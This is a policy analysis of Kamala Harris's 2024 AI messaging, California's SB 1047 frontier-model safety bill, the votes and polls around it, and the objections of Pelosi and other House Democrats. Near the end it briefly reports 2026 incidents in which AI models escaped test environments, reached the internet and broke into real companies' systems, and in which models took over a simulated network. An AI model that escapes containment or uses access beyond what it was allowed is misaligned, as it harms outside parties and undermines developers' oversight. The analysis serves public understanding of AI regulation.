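In the September 10 debate, Harris brought up AI when the moderator asked why the Biden administration had kept some of Trump's tariffs. According to CNN's *2024 Presidential Debate* (2024), a rush transcript, she accused Trump of selling American chips to China that helped modernize its military, then called for investment in American technology "so that we win the race on A.I." and quantum computing. Trump replied that the United States hardly made chips anymore. Brice (2024) noted in *Kamala Harris attacks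 Donald Trump’s tech trade plan during the debate* that the exchange lasted only a few seconds.

Brice complicates the attack by noting that Trump's administration had itself begun restricting technology sales in 2019, when it banned sales to Chinese companies such as Huawei. Harris was probably referring to gaps in those rules. Her point about chips was the closest she came to describing AI as dangerous. Limits on chip exports can reduce catastrophic risk by keeping the ability to train the most powerful models in fewer hands. But Harris was worried about China getting stronger, and she did not say that a model could also be dangerous in American hands.

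Harris's next notable remark on AI came at a Wall Street fundraiser on September 22. The official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris at a Political Event* (Harris, 2024), has one sentence on AI, in which she said her administration would "encourage innovative technologies like AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors". She also promised businesses "consistent and transparent rules of the road", but did not say what the rules for AI would be.

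Three days later, Harris spoke to the Economic Club of Pittsburgh at Carnegie Mellon University, an early center of AI research. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris at a Campaign Event* (Harris, 2024), she promised to "remain dominant in AI and quantum computing, blockchain and other emerging technologies". Near the end of the 40-minute event, she praised Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for starting the university's AI research. She did not mention any risks from AI.

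Newsom was then deciding whether to sign SB 1047, and Harris did not mention the bill in New York or Pittsburgh. In her acceptance speech and at the fundraiser, she warned about a lack of "guardrails", but she was talking about Trump.

The longest statement on AI is in the economic plan that the Harris campaign (2024) published in September. Most of it is about building things faster:

- Tax credits would support strategic industries, including new data centers for AI. Companies would earn more if they worked with unions to protect jobs from automation or planned to rehire existing workers at similar wages.
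- The government would expand and make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers and startups.
- Harris would continue three commitments from Biden's 2023 order: to strengthen innovation and competitiveness, to protect workers and consumers, and to build a skilled federal AI workforce.

Of the campaign's AI proposals, the tax credits most clearly reflected the party's concern about lost jobs. They would have rewarded companies for considering their workers but not penalized those that replaced them. The research pool might have helped with safety, since university researchers often lack the computing power to study large models, but the campaign justified it as a way to stay ahead of China.

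The campaign's three commitments left out the parts of Biden's order on safety testing, reporting on the largest models, civil rights and privacy. The plan also omitted that the order dealt with biological weapons and discrimination. The campaign thus described the most important American policy on AI to voters without mentioning safety. It was writing about the economy, so it had reason to choose the parts that concerned jobs and growth, and the omission does not show that Harris planned to drop the rest.

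Mintz noted that neither Harris nor her party had announced specific AI policies, but predicted that she would build on Biden's order with a focus on safety, privacy and civil rights. This reasonable prediction rested mostly on her record as vice president, and voters who had not followed that record had only the campaign to go by.

In these five statements, Harris did not meet the third test of issue ownership, which was presenting catastrophic risk to voters as a reason to choose Democrats. She also did not campaign on AI bias, deepfakes or wrongful arrests. The common description of Democrats in 2024 as the party focused on AI's present harms fits the platform and many members of Congress much better than it fits Harris.

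Harris's choice to describe AI as a contest with China is a little puzzling given the research on issue ownership. According to Egan, voters trust Republicans more on national security, so she moved a subject on which neither party had an advantage closer to her opponent's strongest issue. Consumer protection would have suited her own reputation better. She may have wanted to reassure voters who doubted her on the economy and security, and a promise to win a race fits more easily into a short speech than an explanation of algorithms.

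### What technology donors wanted

Harris used friendlier language about business while she was trying to win over investors and executives. The Wall Street event raised $27 million, her campaign's biggest single-day total, according to Axios' *Harris embraces crypto, in overture to young men* (2024). Axios described her remarks as an attempt to convince businesspeople that she would work with them more than Biden had.

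The best-known request from a technology donor was about competition law. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member, said in a television interview in July 2024 that he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Khan aggressively opposed mergers, and in January her agency had opened an inquiry into partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. Hoffman's request therefore affected AI companies, but it concerned their market power rather than the safety of their models.

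VCs for Kamala, a group of venture capitalists that formed at the end of July, made no demand about AI in its founding pledge. The signers described themselves as supporters of business and technological progress and argued that their industry depended on strong, trustworthy institutions. They said they could settle other disagreements by talking with leaders who were willing to listen.

There are more signs of pressure over cryptocurrency. Goodman (2024) reported in *Harris pledges to ‘encourage’ crypto, AI* that Harris's remarks in New York were her first public comments on the subject as a candidate, and that they followed weeks of dispute between Democrats who supported the industry and others who worried about consumers. According to Quartz, the businessman Mark Cuban was among the allies who had said that her campaign was interested in learning about AI. That interest is compatible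 with influence but far from proof of it.

The evidence that donors changed Harris's message on AI is circumstantial at best. The timing gives it some support, since the sentence she used at the New York fundraiser reappeared almost unchanged in her economic plan. But she had promised to lead the world in AI a month earlier, in Chicago, and the Biden administration had already made competition with China central to its technology policy. The new part of her New York remarks was the welcome for digital assets. Nothing Hoffman or VCs for Kamala publicly asked for would explain why she stopped talking about catastrophic risk. The campaign lasted 107 days and was mostly about prices, abortion and Trump, which is probably enough to explain it.

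## SB 1047 and the California Democrats who backed it

While Harris campaigned on winning the AI race, California Democrats were finishing SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The legislature amended it ten times before passing it in late August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

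The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) begins with findings that AI could help people create "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons". This is clearly different from a warning about fraud or bias, so the bill meets the first issue-ownership test, which the platform's AI section had failed a few weeks earlier.

### Which models it covered

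SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated the cost itself, excluding salaries and data. The youth group Encode Justice told senators in the spring that no publicly known model was yet this large.

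A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on additional data). If the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, the bill treated the result as a new covered model and the company as its developer.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The cost condition would have kept startups and university labs out of the bill. But if someone had found a way to train a dangerous model for $50 million, that model would have been exempt too, however low the agency set the computing threshold.

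### What counted as a critical harm

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as any of the following when a covered model caused them or materially helped to cause them:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
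- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The third kind covers disasters that a model causes without being told to, the danger MIRI had found missing from the Romney framework. The fourth is vague. The bill also never defined "mass casualties", so courts would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough.

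The bill excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a model repeated a chemistry textbook, for example, its developer would not have been responsible for what a reader did with the information. None of Harris's four London examples would normally have come close to qualifying as harm under the bill.

### What developers would have owed

SB 1047 would have required a developer to do most of the work before it started training a model. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. The bill also required a written "safety and security protocol" describing how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would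 have had to publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or information that other laws kept confidential.

Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add appropriate safeguards. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. These duties would not have applied to testing, but the safety plan would have.

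The legal standard throughout was reasonable care, which is roughly what a sensible company would do in the same position. A court would have considered how good the safety plan was, whether the company followed it, how rigorously it investigated risks and how its plan compared with those of similar developers. The comparison would have exposed a company more careless than its rivals, but if the whole industry had been careless, each company could have cited the others' plans in its defense.

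Unlike the Romney framework, SB 1047 did not require a license. It let each company judge its own safeguards, though the company might later have had to defend that judgment in court.

Several other provisions would have helped outsiders learn what was going on inside the companies:

- **Audits.** From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the company would have published a redacted report.
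- **Signed statements.** The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have sent the attorney general a yearly statement on compliance and on the harms the model might cause.
- **Incident reports.** The company would have had 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.
- **Whistleblowers.** Companies could not have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to the state, or punished them for it. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and even to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill.

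SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to establish the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and whether the customer intended to train one. The companies would also have needed to be able to cut the customer off.

The bill's only provision to help researchers was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. Wiener often cited it as evidence that he wanted to promote innovation as well as safety. But the bill called only for a plan for the cluster, which a 14-member consortium would have written by January 2026 if the legislature funded the work in the budget.

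### Enforcement and the August amendments

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only from 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages, with no fixed cap, and a court order to make the company comply.

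On its face, the final text of SB 1047 let the attorney general sue over any violation. A company with no safety plan could therefore have faced a court order before anyone got hurt, though it probably wouldn't have had to pay the large penalties. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) overstated the effect of the August amendments when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

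The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what else changed that month:

| Before the August amendments | In the final bill |
|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees, would review developers' reports | No division. Reports go to the attorney general |
| Companies certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Companies submit a statement, without the threat of perjury charges |
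| The labor commissioner can also sue | Only the attorney general can sue |
| No release if there is an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm | No release if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will" |
| The state hires consultants to create CalCompute | A consortium plans CalCompute, if there is money |
| Yearly audits start in 2028 | Yearly audits start in 2026 |

The last change made the bill stricter, but the others mostly weakened it or made it cheaper for the state. Losing the division was probably the most serious change, because it would have given California a staff dedicated to understanding frontier models. Without it, the attorney general's lawyers would have had to learn the subject alongside their other work. Wiener told KQED he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state had a large budget deficit.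 He had also taken advice from developers, including Anthropic, which had said in July that it could not support the bill without amendments.

An earlier draft also required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. The final bill omits that rule too.

### An example with two companies

Suppose a company called Alder decides in 2026 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million. Both figures are above the thresholds, so all the requirements described above apply. Before Alder starts training, it must write and publish its safety plan and make sure it can shut the model down.

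Alder wants to release the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This makes testing harder, because Alder has to assess what the model could do after others have changed it, including by removing its safeguards. If Alder finds an unreasonable risk that the model will materially help someone cause a critical harm, it can't release the weights. Otherwise, it publishes them and has 30 days to send the attorney general its first signed statement.

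A second company, Birch, then downloads the model. What Birch owes depends on how much it spends:

| What Birch does | Does Birch become a developer? | Who had to consider the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | No | Alder, before release |
| Fine-tunes it for $2 million | No | Alder, before release |
| Fine-tunes it for $15 million, with 2 × 10^25 operations | No, because it used too little computing | Alder, before release |
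| Fine-tunes it for $30 million, with 4 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Birch for the new model, Alder for the original |

In the last case, Birch needs its own safety plan before it begins fine-tuning, and later its own tests, audits and signed statements. In the other three cases, it has no developer duties under the bill, though other laws still apply.

Suppose Birch spends $2 million, and someone uses its version to shut down a region's water supply, causing $600 million in damage. The attorney general would mainly ask whether Alder took reasonable care before the release. If Alder had tested how easily a small company could adapt the model for hacking, and had found that the adapted model added little to what attackers could already do, it would have a decent defense. If Alder had never tested for this, it could owe a penalty of up to $15 million plus damages.

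The drafting is flawed here. The bill required developers to consider "derivatives" of their models as well as the models themselves, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes Birch's $2 million version and most other cheap modifications. Alder's lawyers would certainly have raised this point, but Alder would probably still be responsible, because its safety plan had to address fine-tuning at any price and because its original model could have "materially enabled" the attack.

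Alder could not stop the attack by shutting down its model, and the bill did not require it to. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Nearly all the protection for a model with public weights therefore had to come before release.

That is also why the bill worried people who value open models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that it would discourage companies from releasing them and so make it harder for researchers to spot problems. He thought the state should regulate harmful uses, not the technology. He was right about the incentive, since a company that can't predict what strangers will do with its model has a reason to withhold the weights. It is hard to know how many releases this would have stopped. The bill covered only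 the most expensive models, and Alder could still have published its weights if careful testing had found no unreasonable risk of a catastrophe. Ng's alternative would have done little to protect the water supply, because attacking one is already a crime.

### The coalition behind the bill

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that promote it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors, which wanted rather different things from it:

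- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction warning, wanted precautions against catastrophe.
- Economic Security California Action was mainly concerned about corporate power. It complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and it wanted the pricing rules that later disappeared.
- Encode Justice wanted rigorous testing before release and monitoring afterward.

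Encode Justice had also signed the letter that praised Harris for turning public attention to immediate harms. Its support for SB 1047 suggests that people in this debate can worry about both bias and catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, also voted for SB 1047, and in the same session she wrote a bill against discrimination by automated decision tools.

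The CalMatters page lists 41 organizations that supported SB 1047 in the spring. Many were AI safety groups, small technology companies or student clubs, and the only union was a council of ironworkers. The nine opponents were all business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition broadened later in the summer, when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 actors, directors and other artists asked Newsom to sign the bill. Performers already had a dispute with AI companies over digital copies of their voices and faces, an issue SB 1047 did not address.

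Elon Musk, who ran an AI company that the bill might have covered, posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other.

The most prominent scientific support came on August 7 in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. The signers were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no license, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not make companies automatically liable for a disaster.

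They mainly argued that companies should be responsible for preventing AI's dangers, while admitting that nobody knew exactly what the risks were or when they would appear. They thought some catastrophic ones could emerge within years. If the dangers really were science fiction, they added, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. That argument is clever but not quite fair, because a company still has to pay for audits, lawyers and delays even if the danger never appears. Their stronger point was that large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. If the companies meant to keep those promises, the extra cost of a law should have been modest.

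Bengio and colleagues also predicted that rejecting the bill would look like an even clearer mistake within a year, once more capable systems came out. Their timing was probably too early. The break-ins by AI models that changed minds in Congress came two years later and fell far short of a critical harm. But SB 1047 might have required companies to report them within 72 hours, since its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

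Employees of AI companies also influenced the debate. In June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a statement by current and former staff. They described dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, a worse outcome than the harms in the bill.

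### The floor votes

Opposition grew as the bill advanced. Nobody voted against it in its three Senate committees. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that in one of them, on May 16, all five Democrats voted yes and neither Republican voted. The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, and its three Assembly committees then approved it by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3.

Press reports of the Assembly's floor vote on August 28 conflict. KQED gave the result as 41–16 in its article and 41–9 in a photo caption. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), has 48 in favor and 16 against. Since 41 votes are a majority of the 80 seats, reporters may have written down the count when the bill reached that number, before other members had added their votes. The journal lists names without parties, but the parties are easy to add:

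| | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Two of the nine Democrats who did not vote were out sick. The seven who voted no included Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, and Jacqui Irwin, who had her own bill to make developers disclose what data they train on. The two Republicans who voted for the bill were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

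The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote on it again, and approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Democrats then held 31 Senate seats and Republicans nine, so this was probably a party-line vote with one Democrat not voting. Senate Republicans had apparently gone from mostly ignoring the bill to opposing it in three months, even though Wiener had weakened it during that time.

These votes are the best evidence that some elected Democrats were willing to take responsibility for catastrophic risk in 2024. SB 1047 meets the second issue-ownership test, on binding rules, more fully than Biden's order did, because a company could have faced a lawsuit over what it released as well as what it failed to report. About three quarters of Assembly Democrats voted for the bill less than two weeks after Pelosi and eight House Democrats came out against it, which also counts toward the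 fourth test. The amendments weakened the bill considerably but kept the duty of reasonable care and a way to enforce it.

### What polls of Californians found

Supporters often said the public was behind them, and polls supported the claim. The AI Policy Institute asked Californians about SB 1047 three times in July and August 2024. Support rose from 59% to 65% and then 70%, while opposition rose from 20% to 25% and then fell to 13%. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, paid for another poll, in which 77% backed a requirement that companies test AI models for safety risks.

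The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got the reverse result from its own poll, with 28% in favor and 46% against.

The polls' wording explains most of the difference. The AI Policy Institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate precautions. That fairly summarizes the bill's purpose but omits any drawbacks or objections, and few people oppose appropriate precautions. The Chamber described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and said that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave California.

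Neither question was neutral, but the Chamber's was much less accurate. SB 1047 did not let any agency decide how to build a model, and its safety rules would have applied to a startup only if it spent at least $10 million on computing for a single model. The AI Policy Institute's polls are therefore better evidence, though they mostly show support for the general idea. Few respondents probably knew much about the bill before the pollster described it, so the 70% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many Californians would still have supported it after a month of advertisements from each side.

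## Pelosi and eight House Democrats against SB 1047

Between August 7 and August 19, 2024, as the California legislature was finishing SB 1047, some of the state's best-known Democrats in Congress published three letters and two statements against the bill. Most said they supported AI rules in principle. They raised six main objections to the bill, some of which have held up much better than others.

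### The exchange of letters

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote first, on August 7. She was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which handles AI. She told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to move so quickly. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, contains most of the arguments others later made. She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill focused on speculative dangers. She also feared it would discourage companies from sharing their models and push some of them out of California. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

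Wiener answered on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns and that some of her claims were factually wrong. The remark about speed puzzled him because he had published an outline 11 months earlier, and the bill had since passed five committees and the Senate.

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, came out against SB 1047 on August 13. He agreed that AI needed legislation and listed misinformation, deepfakes and a widening wealth gap among the risks. But he thought the bill would be "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

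On August 15, Lofgren and Khanna joined Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, GovTech reported. They repeated Lofgren's main objections and added that the best way to stop AI-assisted weapons was to control the physical tools needed to make them. An Assembly committee approved an amended version of the bill the same day.

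Pelosi's statement followed on August 16. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She relied largely on other people's arguments, citing Lofgren, the eight members' letter and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford. She said she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property.

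Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on August 19. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" in the amended bill but still wanted the Assembly to reject it because they thought its basic design was wrong.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's three sponsors, replied to Pelosi and the eight in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. He found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state, and accused them of echoing industry talking points. He corrected several of their mistakes but made at least one himself. He wrote that 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047, but that figure came from a poll question about requiring safety tests.

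### Was the science of testing ready?

Lofgren argued that developers had no standard test to reliably determine whether a model might cause a critical harm. She said the bill would still require companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist from NIST, the standards agency, and would base their legal liability on it.

Lofgren and Eshoo added that AI safety researchers disagreed about basic definitions. One of their examples was *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that apparent sudden jumps in what models can do often come from how researchers score the tests. But a model that improves smoothly can still become dangerous, although its developer has a better chance of anticipating the danger.

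Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would run such tests. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear. Gandhi said the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July, which Wiener more carefully called a detailed draft.

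Lofgren was right about the state of the science, and two years later she is still partly right. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Leading developers still make mistakes like that, so a court would have had trouble deciding what a reasonable test looked like in 2024.

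That argument is a good one against the part of SB 1047 that barred the release of a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, since a developer has to measure the risk to obey the rule. It is much weaker against making companies write a safety plan, publish it and report incidents, none of which requires a perfect test. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

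Companies have less reason to develop good tests when no law makes them run any, and Lofgren did not discuss this drawback of waiting for better tests. Gandhi made roughly this point when he wrote that the bill would encourage safety work at the frontier.

### Were the dangers hypothetical?

Lofgren wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She cited these harms as a reason to reject a bill about catastrophic risks, whereas Harris had argued in London for considering both.

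Wiener answered that the bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks, dangers that Biden's executive order also covered, and not about extinction. As for present harms, he explained that California legislators usually pass a separate bill for each problem, while Congress often puts many into one package. He listed nine other bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes, sexual images, discrimination and labels for AI content, and said about 30 AI bills were still pending that session. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 were opposing those bills too.

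This seems to me a complete answer to the complaint about neglect.

 Nobody expects a bill on earthquake safety to deal with floods.

The claim that the dangers were hypothetical is separate and harder to settle. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, put it more strongly in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the same is true of any kind of disaster before it first happens. Lofgren cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in which Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to tell how much risk open models added. That finding does not show that the models were safe.

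Some later evidence supports her on biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial could have missed a small effect, and it tested novices, not trained biologists. Newer models have also overtaken the mid-2025 models it used.

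By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, according to the model's system card. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and its judgments do not contradict the trial, which tested older models. How much AI would help a real attacker is still uncertain.

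The evidence on cyberattacks is much worse for the opponents. Lofgren did not mention them in either of her letters to Sacramento, although SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure. Gandhi did mention them, citing a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 to do rudimentary web hacking.

According to Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face before anyone contained them. Anthropic's four cases came to light over the following weeks. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at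 the start, so a well-defended power company would be a harder target.

None of these incidents came close to what SB 1047 defined as a critical harm. But AI models have now broken into real companies without their developers intending it, so it is no longer fair to call the underlying danger hypothetical.

### Would the bill have hurt open models?

Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Small companies would then lose access to technology they could not afford to build. She also warned that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses built around a model, because no entrepreneur would build a product that the developer could turn off. Li had a similar worry about students and researchers, who already had far less data and computing power than large companies, according to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber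 of Commerce's news service.

The complaint about kill switches was mostly wrong, as Wiener told her, because the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Customers who use a model through the developer's own service already depend on the developer to keep it running.

Lofgren had a stronger argument about liability. Gandhi replied that expensive fine-tuning would shift responsibility to whoever did it, but the original developer could still have faced a lawsuit over cheaper modifications. Lofgren acknowledged that the dangers of open models might one day justify such a precaution. She relied on a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, which advised against restricting open models "at this time" and recommended monitoring them for risks.

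Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the bill would strengthen the largest AI companies. They argued that if only a few firms had to comply, those firms could gain influence over the regulators. Khanna instead objected that the bill would punish small businesses. The bill's safety rules applied to almost no small firms, so both criticisms can be right only if those firms suffer indirectly, by losing access to open models.

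Khanna has since given evidence for both sides of this argument. In December 2026 he said that attackers were already using Chinese open-weight models to launch automated attacks, and that these models had far fewer safeguards than American ones (IANS, *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, 2026). If he is right, open models can be as dangerous as Wiener feared. But SB 1047 would not have stopped a Chinese developer that did no business in California, and it might have left defenders with fewer American models.

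### Would companies have left California?

Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. That could have cost the state substantial tax revenue. According to one estimate in a Publicnow article that makes the business case against the bill, the AI-related sector generated about $1.86 billion in state income taxes in 2023.

The bill would still have covered a company that left California but kept its customers there. Wiener added that people had wrongly predicted companies would leave over California's privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who thought reasonable rules would strengthen Silicon Valley's advantage.

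Neither Wiener nor Gandhi addressed Lofgren's example of a company withholding a product. Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the rules there. It did so even though the EU has more than ten times California's population, so a large market does not guarantee that a company will accept its rules.

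The laws in California, New York and Illinois are a partial test of whether developers would withdraw from a state to avoid its AI rules. A developer avoiding all three laws would now have to give up customers in three large states, which makes withdrawal less attractive than it was in 2024. But these laws are milder than SB 1047, especially on liability, so companies' willingness to accept them does not prove they would have accepted Wiener's bill.

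### Should Congress have acted instead?

Lofgren and Eshoo said they had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal preemption, but they thought AI was different because it affected national security, competition with China and future international agreements, which only the federal government can negotiate. Their committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus, and both had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Pelosi pointed to a bipartisan House task force on AI led by Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

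According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI similarly argued that federal action was more suitable because the bill focused on national security risks, such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons.

Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". This was an exaggeration, as Lofgren's own 2020 law shows, though it organized research and did not regulate companies. Gandhi argued more persuasively that Congress can override a state law at any time, so California could act first without preventing a national standard later.

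The weakness in Gandhi's argument is that overriding state laws is easy in theory but hard to get through Congress. This became clearer in 2026, when House Democrats rejected Trahan and Obernolte's draft with a three-year freeze. A state law that Gandhi presented as a stopgap could therefore last for many years.

Even so, the opponents' prediction proved inaccurate. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024). Less than four months later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

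In 2025, Doris Matsui, who had not signed the letter against SB 1047, led a group of California House Democrats in opposing a Republican plan to suspend state AI laws, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui. In a letter that November, her office attacked a proposed executive order that would have withheld broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Lofgren and Eshoo were probably right that one good federal law would be better than fifty state ones, but in August 2024 California had to choose between a state law and waiting for a federal one that might not come.

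### Would it be better to control the ingredients of weapons?

Lofgren and Eshoo argued for stopping AI-assisted weapons with federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They said California could not prevent someone in another state from publishing a modified model, which Californians could then download. They concluded that the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build such weapons.

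Wiener had replied to Lofgren before she made this argument, and Gandhi did not address it. It deserves an answer, because controls on materials work regardless of which model a customer used. A supplier that refuses to sell dangerous DNA stops even a customer who used a foreign model that no American law covers. The trial by Hong and colleagues also somewhat supports the idea that practical laboratory work is a serious obstacle, though it did not test DNA screening.

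But model safeguards and supplier checks work well together, since either could fail and a terrorist would have to get past both. The supplier checks were also weaker than the letter's reference to "robust controls" suggests, because Biden's DNA screening rules covered only buyers with federal research money.

Physical controls would also not address the other harms the bill covers. Someone who uses a model to attack a water system needs no pathogen or uranium, and a model that commits crimes on its own may need only an internet connection. Physical controls were the most useful suggestion in the letters, but they were more a reason to pass another law alongside SB 1047 than a reason to reject it.

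### What the opponents would have supported

The opponents supported parts of the bill. Lofgren favored its protections for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. After the amendments, she and Eshoo also praised its public reporting requirements, which they thought would reveal more about frontier models and their risks.

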